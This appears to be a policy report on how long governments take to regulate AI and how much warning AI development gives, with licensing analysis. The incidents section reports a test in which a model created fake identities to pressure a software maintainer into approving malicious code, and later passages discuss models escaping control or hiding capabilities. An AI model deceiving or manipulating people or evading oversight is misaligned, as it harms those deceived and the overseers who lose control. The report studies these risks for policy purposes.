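The European Commission designed its proposal for AI systems with specific purposes. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and the Council (which represents the member states) and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A new proposal would probably have taken longer, since the original took 45 months to produce its first binding rule. Lawmakers could add the new provisions to a bill that was already well advanced, as with the American drug bill of 1938.

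Technical standards caused the next delay. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act, so businesses wanted to see the standards before the high-risk rules applied. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and points their developers to a code of practice instead. The code is available sooner, but developers who follow it do not get the same presumption of compliance.

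With the standards late, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers split these changes from a larger package and fast-tracked them to meet that deadline. The EU can evidently change a law in about eight months, at least when a deadline is close and the main change is to give businesses more time.

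The law firm also notes that the extra time does not materially reduce the work companies have to do. Raposo (2026) similarly argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act overregulates and that the EU has gained time without fixing this. The amendment also added one new restriction, a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

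*Governing rapid technological change* is a Delphi study, which questioned a panel of experts who follow EU policy in successive rounds. In the first round, in mid-2024, 18 of the 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. The other four were neutral. The researchers had invited 203 people, and only two of those who answered worked in industry, so the result is a rough guide to opinion. It also doesn't show how large the gaps would be. In a second round, when asked what would keep the AI Act up to date, the panel put the most weight on giving the authorities enough resources to enforce it.

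### California, New York and Illinois

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier-AI law, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after strong opposition from AI companies. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on computing providers and auditors.

Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 took about 12 months from introduction to application, or 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047.

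New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and its duties apply from 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which has similar rules and also requires developers to use outside evaluators.

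*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding AI bills failed, while milder ones that resemble existing industry practice passed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both required outside evaluation at some point, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills were signed. The time these laws took to pass and apply is therefore poor evidence of how long a stricter instrument, such as licensing, would take.

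Several basic questions about California's SB 53 were still open after it took effect, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published about a year after the law passed. They included which companies the law should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, with companies disclosing how they manage risks and government bodies checking the disclosures. If this works, a transparency law could lengthen the warning time for a stricter law by showing officials the danger earlier.

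### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has moved faster than any of these legislatures. In January 2022 it published draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video. The rules require providers to label such content and tell users that it is synthetic. The regulator issued the final version on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023.

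China's regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. They require providers of public services to use lawfully obtained training data and keep output within China's content rules. The regulator had therefore needed a second set of rules within a year of its deep synthesis rules. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, calls the deep synthesis rules a striking case of rapid obsolescence, because ChatGPT made both their provisions and their vocabulary outdated. This slightly overstates the case, since the generative AI measures require providers to label images and video according to the deep synthesis rules.

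The regulator could issue both sets of rules without a new statute from the national legislature. Existing agency authority was also the main advantage in the fastest American cases, such as the trading halts after the flash crash. Chinese regulators also face much less resistance from courts, opposition parties and the press than regulators in Europe or the United States, so a democracy could not expect to match these times just by giving an agency more power.

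| Law | Text published | First duties apply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
| China, deep synthesis rules | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 11 |
| China, generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 |

If governments had published each text on the day an 18-month warning began, SB 53 and both Chinese rules would have applied before the harm arrived, but the RAISE Act and the AI Act would not have. This comparison understates the time needed, because the months in the table exclude drafting. The Commission issued a white paper on AI 14 months before its proposal, and more than half of OSHA's average time passed before it published a draft.

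### Congress

The US Senate was holding forums on AI in October 2023. Beier and MacCarthy were still calling for a federal statute in July 2026, in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. Several proposals existed by then. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, mentions a bipartisan House draft called the Great American AI Act and a blueprint from OpenAI, both from around the start of June. A Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models goes further than any of the state laws.

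Much of the debate has been about state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch federal law that would override state AI laws the White House considers burdensome. Depending on its wording, such a law could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act within a year or two of their taking effect, even if they still suited the technology.

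The executive branch has acted faster with powers it already had. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

As of early December 2026, the present Congress has only a few weeks left. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to start again in the Congress elected on 3 November. If a member introduces a bill in January 2027 and the president signs it nine months later, about as long as SB 53 took, it will become law around October 2027. A statute that sets out the duties itself, as SB 53 does, could then apply from the start of 2028. If the statute instead orders an agency to write the detailed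 rules, and the agency takes a little over a year to draft them and another year to finalise them, the rules will be ready around the end of 2029.

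## How much warning AI development gives

A US rule that is ready at the end of 2029 protects people only from dangers that arrive after that. Governments can get advance notice of such dangers from trends in what models can do, evidence inside AI companies, incidents, and the interval before a new capability becomes cheap or openly available. The notice ranges from a few years to none, and the earliest evidence is often too weak to make a government act.

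### Capability trends

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the longest tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

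A trend like this can give a year or two of notice. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Going from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, would take 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months. But nobody knows what task length makes a model dangerous, and 16 hours was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

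Trends can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to past scores, including a straight line and a curve that keeps steepening, and compared how well each predicted scores that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. An official who had extended the earlier straight line would have overestimated the time available.

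In any case, a trend line may not prompt a government to act. In all seven of the American cases described earlier, the trigger was something more concrete, such as an explosion, a poisoning or a letter from prominent scientists.

### Evidence from inside the companies

AI companies use their own models before anyone else does, so they usually have the earliest evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each category from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

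In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading roughly means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work in August, but did none of it fully autonomously. The rise in the share Claude led probably exaggerates how suddenly it improved, because a task counts only once Claude moves from collaborating to leading, and many tasks may have been just short of that in February. Another limitation is that Anthropic's own model did the rating.

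METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

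The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

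People outside Anthropic could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The steeper trend becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

The news also reached the public late. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document stated this with less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe,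 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement 113 days after that date. If an 18-month warning could have begun in mid-July, governments without inside access lost almost four months of it.

Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of it. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He seems to have meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with the October finding if people still set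 the overall pace. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. They were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases is weak evidence of how fast the underlying capability improved.

Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026) tried to infer researchers' productivity from the code they produce. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

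### Why self-improvement could shorten the warning

With recursive self-improvement, better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at today's pace. If the pace doubles every six months, the capability arrives after 13.5 months. The first six months bring six months' worth of progress at today's pace, the next six bring 12 months' worth, and the remaining six months' worth takes a month and a half. A law that takes 18 months to set up would be ready in time if the pace stayed constant, but four and a half months late if it doubled every six months.

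METR's twofold figure implies that AI is already speeding up individual researchers by much more than two times, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Her calculation starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. Call their growth rates *c* and *m*. Overall progress is then *c* + *m*, and if it doubles while compute grows as before, efficiency must grow at

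2(*c* + *m*) − *c* = 2*m* + *c*,

which is 2 + *c*/*m* times its old rate. If compute and efficiency used to grow equally fast, the factor is 3. If efficiency grew twice as fast as compute, it is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to run experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product, so raising output by a factor of 2 to 3 through labour alone takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, but METR criticised this kind of self-report in May. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*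 that he thought even a factor of four was very unlikely.

The same calculation shows what could slow the process down. If experiment compute stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour produces only ten times the research. Improvements also get harder to find. If each generation of models makes research 50 percent faster but the next takes twice as much work, the interval between generations grows from 12 months to 16 and then 21. If the next takes only 25 percent more work, the interval shrinks to 10 months and then about eight. One of the main disagreements about how soon very capable AI will arrive is which of these cases applies.

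The need for people is another limit. Human review has become the slow step as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

These limits may not hold for long. If models learned to choose experiments better than people do, a laboratory would learn more from the same compute, and a shortage of compute would slow progress less. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

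### Incidents

Incidents prompt governments to act more reliably than measurements do, but they come later. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real computer systems during testing. Anthropic later acknowledged that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

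Incidents give useful warning only if small ones come before large ones. This is likely for hacking, because attacks vary in size and companies can study the early ones. It is less likely for an engineered disease, because the first successful release might be catastrophic. Clumsy attempts by weaker models to escape human control would be a warning, but a more capable model might avoid any attempt it predicted people would notice.

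Even a clear incident may not be enough. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act 14 years after the *Aetna* explosion.

### The adaptation buffer

When a frontier model first gains a dangerous capability, criminals may not be able to use it for some time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She says it starts when people can clearly foresee a particular capability and ends when that capability is widely available. During that time, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power and water companies improve their security or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

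The buffer ends because a given capability gets cheaper, even while the best models get more expensive to train. Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often run a task that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. Trying to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands therefore means watching more and more people. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urges governments to reduce the harm that a given spread of AI would do.

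The delay before open-weight models catch up makes up much of the buffer, and it may be short. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and the gap was still a matter of months in late 2026. Epoch AI's estimate compares general capability, so it may be wrong for a specific skill such as designing pathogens. It also compares released models, so it excludes any time a company keeps a model to itself before releasing it. If that time is three months, and an open-weight equivalent follows three months after the release, the full gap is six months. The public can prepare during the first three months only if the company tells them what the model can do.

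Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting them. If testers forecast a capability six months before any model has it, and open-weight models gain it three months after the first model does, defenders have nine months. Doubling the forecasting lead to 12 months would give them 15.

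She does not expect this always to be enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also does not apply the idea to loss of control, because that danger comes from the frontier model itself and can begin before anyone else has a copy.

### The case for slow arrival

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is much more time than this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because it depends on how fast people, firms and institutions change. Factories took almost 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI is similar, even a sudden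 advance in a laboratory would leave years to respond to its effects.

The argument is strongest for economic harm. Before an employer can replace a department with a capable new model, it has to connect the model to its systems, work out who is liable for mistakes and persuade customers to accept the change. But spending on AI suggests that adoption is faster than the electricity example implies. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue can grow this quickly, especially from a low base, while most firms change little, so these figures weaken the case that adoption will take 40 years but don't rule out ten.

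Slow adoption can make misuse worse. A criminal group needs no board approval or new procurement rules, and a few capable attackers are enough to do serious harm. The defenders include hospitals and water utilities, which are among the slowest adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that defences outside the model, such as email filters, have long protected people who did nothing themselves. That works where a few large firms can install the defence for everybody. A related essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that misuse is a real risk but warns that extraordinary measures have serious drawbacks. It notes that nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. This is a good argument against trying to block access for ever, but it does not lengthen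 the buffer.

The argument is weakest for loss of control, because AI companies are the fastest adopters. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. A model that escaped control would already have access to the systems its developer had given it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is not the same as power, and that companies can restrict a model's access and monitor its actions. Those precautions might well prevent a disaster, but they have to be in place beforehand, and slow adoption by the rest of the economy gives the companies no extra time to install them.

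### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts for highly capable AI range from 2027 to the 2040s, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data on AI-led research and projected near-full automation of that research by the end of 2027. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May 2026 that he saw a 60 percent chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, according to the financial news site Futunn. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median estimate of about three years to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work.

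For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The survey predates most of the progress described here, so it is weak evidence for a late date. The forecasts of earlier dates also have problems, because Todd's extrapolates from less than a year of data and Clark works for a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

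Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI development. Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Clark reprints a statement in which staff from the major Western laboratories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would accelerate progress. They ask for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

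### Rough ranges for each harm

The ranges below are judgements, and the evidence does not support anything more precise.

| Harm | Warning time | When the warning starts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 months to 2 years | A frontier model demonstrates the capability |
| Economic harm | 1 to 10 years | Models can do a large share of office work, and some employers begin replacing staff |
| Loss of control | None to 3 years | Credible evidence that AI is speeding up AI research |

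Capabilities that could be misused reach open-weight models after three months on average, and cheap hardware after roughly two years. These delays provide warning only if companies keep attackers away from the frontier model itself. If someone steals it or gets past its safeguards, there may be no warning.

The range for economic harm is wide because no one knows much about how quickly employers will reorganise. This harm would build up gradually, so a late response could still prevent much of it.

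Loss of control could come without warning if models hide what they can do, or if a company keeps the evidence to itself. It could also be more than three years away, or never happen, if research runs into the limits described earlier. If METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 prompts a government to act, and the danger arrives when AI research is almost fully automated (the end of 2027, on Todd's extrapolation), the warning is just under 14 months. A law as quick as California's SB 53, which took 12 months from introduction to application, would apply less than two months before the danger arrives. One that took as long as New York's RAISE Act would be about eight months late.

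## Licensing of AI developers and models

A licensing law offers stronger protection than the reporting laws in California and New York, but takes longer to put into practice because somebody has to be ready to judge whether a model is safe.

### From statute to renewal

Licensing starts with a statute that prohibits some activity without permission, such as releasing a model above a certain level of capability. The government then chooses or creates an agency to grant that permission. The agency has to hire people who can examine frontier models, many of whom work for the companies it will regulate, and write the standards a model must meet. Developers don't know what to put in an application until those standards are written. Agency staff check the developer's evidence, ask for more if it is insufficient, and recommend a decision. The agency grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions,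 and the company can appeal an unfavourable decision, usually to a court. The company also has to renew the licence when it expires and amend it when the product changes.

How much warning time licensing needs depends a lot on whether a product can be sold before the agency decides. Under the American drug act of 1938, an application normally took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so drugs could reach the market because the agency was slow. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for approval. A rule like the one from 1962 protects the public from the day it becomes binding, even if the agency has not yet decided any applications. The condition *S* + *u* ≤ *W* then simplifies to *S* ≤ *W*, and the burden of a slow review falls on developers and their customers.

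Congress could in principle ban unlicensed releases from the day the president signs the law. This would amount to a moratorium until the agency was ready to issue licenses, so Congress would probably add a grace period. The estimates below therefore cover the time until an agency can make licensing decisions.

### How long agencies take to open and to decide

| Agency | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
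| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Statute, October 1974 | Opening, January 1975 | 3 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Statute, July 2010 | Takes over its powers, July 2011 | 12 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Statute, August 1954 | First permits for private power reactors, May 1956 | 20 |
| CFPB | Statute, July 2010 | Main mortgage rule takes effect, January 2014 | 42 |
| FDA, priority drug review | Filing date | Target for a decision | 6 |
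| FDA, standard drug review | Filing date | Target for a decision | 10 |
| NRC, Vogtle reactors in Georgia | Application, March 2008 | Licence, February 2012 | 46 |

The NRC opened so quickly because it inherited the staff and rules of the Atomic Energy Commission. The older commission is a better precedent for AI licensing. In 1954 it employed reactor experts but had never licensed a private power company, and it did not issue its licensing rules until January 1956. The US Commerce Department's AI safety researchers are in a similar position, since they have tested models but do not license them.

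An agency can open with much of its work still undone. The CFPB, which regulates consumer lending, had no director until January 2012, and without one it could not supervise payday lenders and other nonbank firms. Its main mortgage rule, which requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay, took effect two years later.

The FDA's clock starts 60 days after a company submits its application, so the company waits 12 months for a standard review. More funding can shorten reviews. Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees from 1992 to hire reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. These figures exclude clinical trials, which usually take years. An AI agency that demanded new kinds of evidence would also have to wait for developers to produce it.

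Reactor licensing is slower, and a design can change before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certifies it. The company NuScale applied for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016. The NRC finished its safety evaluation in August 2020 and certified the 50-megawatt design in January 2023. By then NuScale had switched to a 77-megawatt version, which it submitted that month. The NRC approved that version in May 2025. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines of at most 18 months for new reactors.

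### A new model every three months

Frontier models change much faster than reactors. Suppose developers submit a new model every three months and each review takes ten months, the FDA's standard target. Model A arrives in month 0, and models B, C and D follow in months 3, 6 and 9. The agency decides on A in month 10, when three newer models are already awaiting decisions.

With one review team, the agency decides on B in month 20, which is 17 months after submission, and on C in month 30, which is 24 months after submission. Each further model waits seven months longer than the one before. Four teams would clear the queue, because each review takes ten months and a new model is submitted every three, but the newest approved model would still be at least three models behind the newest one submitted.

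Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who has joined OpenAI, thinks delays like this would be very expensive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that developers earn most of their return in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces that return. The example suggests that the loss depends on who else has to wait. If every competitor faces the same ten-month delay, approvals still come three months apart, and each model leads the market for as long as it would have without licensing. The company does lose if a foreign or open-weight competitor can release without waiting for approval. In either case, its investors wait ten months longer for the first revenue.

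The wait protects the public less than its length implies, because a licence for release doesn't restrict how the developer uses models inside the company. While the agency examines A, the developer can use B, C and D internally, including for research on their successors. If the developer instead needed a decision on each model before starting the next, the interval between models would grow from three months to 13.

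### Proposals for approving frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licences for deploying a model and for developing one. A deployment licence is closer to what governments require in other high-risk industries, but the paper says it may not be enough for models that could cause large-scale harm, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. It therefore suggests also licensing development. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that a model can gain dangerous capabilities after passing its tests, for instance when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. A one-time approval before release would miss these capabilities.

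In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) favours an approval regime but lists seven recommendations, three of them urgent, to carry out before governments apply one to frontier models. A government that wants the option of licensing in a few years would therefore have to start the groundwork now, even if it has not yet decided to license anything.

Recent bills in Washington would require less. Stan reports that under the Senate draft, a company could go to federal court if the government blocked its model. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to block a model. A judge could halt one only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's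 draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

A power to block needs less set-up than a licence, because most models go ahead without any government decision. But the government has to find the danger itself and prove it in time. Under Anthropic's wording, it would also have to show that the harm was imminent, which is hard for a capability that nobody has yet misused.

Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. They propose this for regulation in general, but it would suit licensing too. An agency could spend ten months examining a developer's security, testing and management, then one month checking each new model, and finish each check before the next model arrived.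 But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and one month may be too short to detect the danger.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

An American licensing law would probably be challenged in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether such a law would survive, using the example of one that requires approval before a company trains a model, releases its weights (the trained parameters) or sells access to it.

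The main constitutional question is whether a model counts as speech protected by the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. The courts treated source code as speech when people used it to exchange ideas, but an appeals court distinguished it from object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, since nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They think training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write and read them, and they expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model. None of this is settled, because the Bernstein ruling never became binding precedent.

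Even if courts treat models as speech, Mark and Scher expect them to allow a licensing scheme with proper procedures. Those procedures could limit how long a review takes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that officials who license speech must decide within a short, fixed period and that a court must rule promptly on any refusal. A ten-month review would be hard to defend under that rule. A court that treated models as tools would probably give the agency more time.

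Secrecy rules for AI research would face a harder test, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Mark and Scher see administrative law as the bigger obstacle to licensing. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before making decisions of great economic and political importance, so the executive branch could not base a full licensing regime on existing statutes. Even if Congress granted that authority, ordinary rule-making might be too slow for AI. They also advise legislators to specify what a licence entitles a company to and when the entitlement begins, because the government generally has to offer a fair procedure before taking an entitlement away.

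### Regulators that already have the power

Utah has avoided most of this delay for one narrow use. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI there to issue new prescriptions for acne. Practising medicine in Utah ordinarily requires a licence, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office can relax such a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement.

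ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how Nolla's permission to prescribe widens in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the next stage, covering up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus any case with a side effect. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

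The patient numbers are small for a safety test. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6 percent. This uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, since the AI cannot prescribe oral drugs and a patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin.

The Utah legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. The office made its first agreement on AI prescribing, with a company called Doctronic, 17 months later, in October 2025. It had already made an agreement with another company, ElizaChat, according to Government Technology. The office does not publish how long an application takes, but its *Regulatory Relief Process* lists eight steps, including a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, outside review and a trial of the product.

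Doctronic's pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, has been more contentious. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board signed a letter about it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Under Nolla's 95 percent threshold, the pilot would have stayed in the first stage. The state has since tightened the conditions, which it could do without a new statute. It now requires each group of medicines to complete 250 prescriptions before advancing, and it has removed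 two drugs from the list.

Utah could start quickly because the prohibition already existed and the state only had to decide when to relax it. Regulators of medicines, banks and aircraft could do something similar. Salvador notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. No comparable prohibition covers the release of a general-purpose model, so this approach does little about misuse or loss of control.

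For those dangers, the federal government has used powers meant for other purposes. The export controls of June 2026 came with about 90 minutes' notice, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The same month, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, as CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reports. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball calls the result a de facto licensing regime, although the testing programme behind it is officially voluntary. This approach is fast, but 90 minutes' notice gives a company no real chance to present evidence before the controls take effect.

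### Objections to licensing

Critics worry that licensing would protect the companies that already dominate AI. Large developers can pay for lawyers and wait ten months more easily than a new competitor can, and they have the expertise the agency needs. They also help write the rules, as Anthropic did with its draft bill. Legislators can exempt small developers, which covers most start-ups, but a start-up that wants to train a frontier model would still face the full process. Outside bodies with their own standing, like Utah's medical board, can make it harder for companies to capture the agency.

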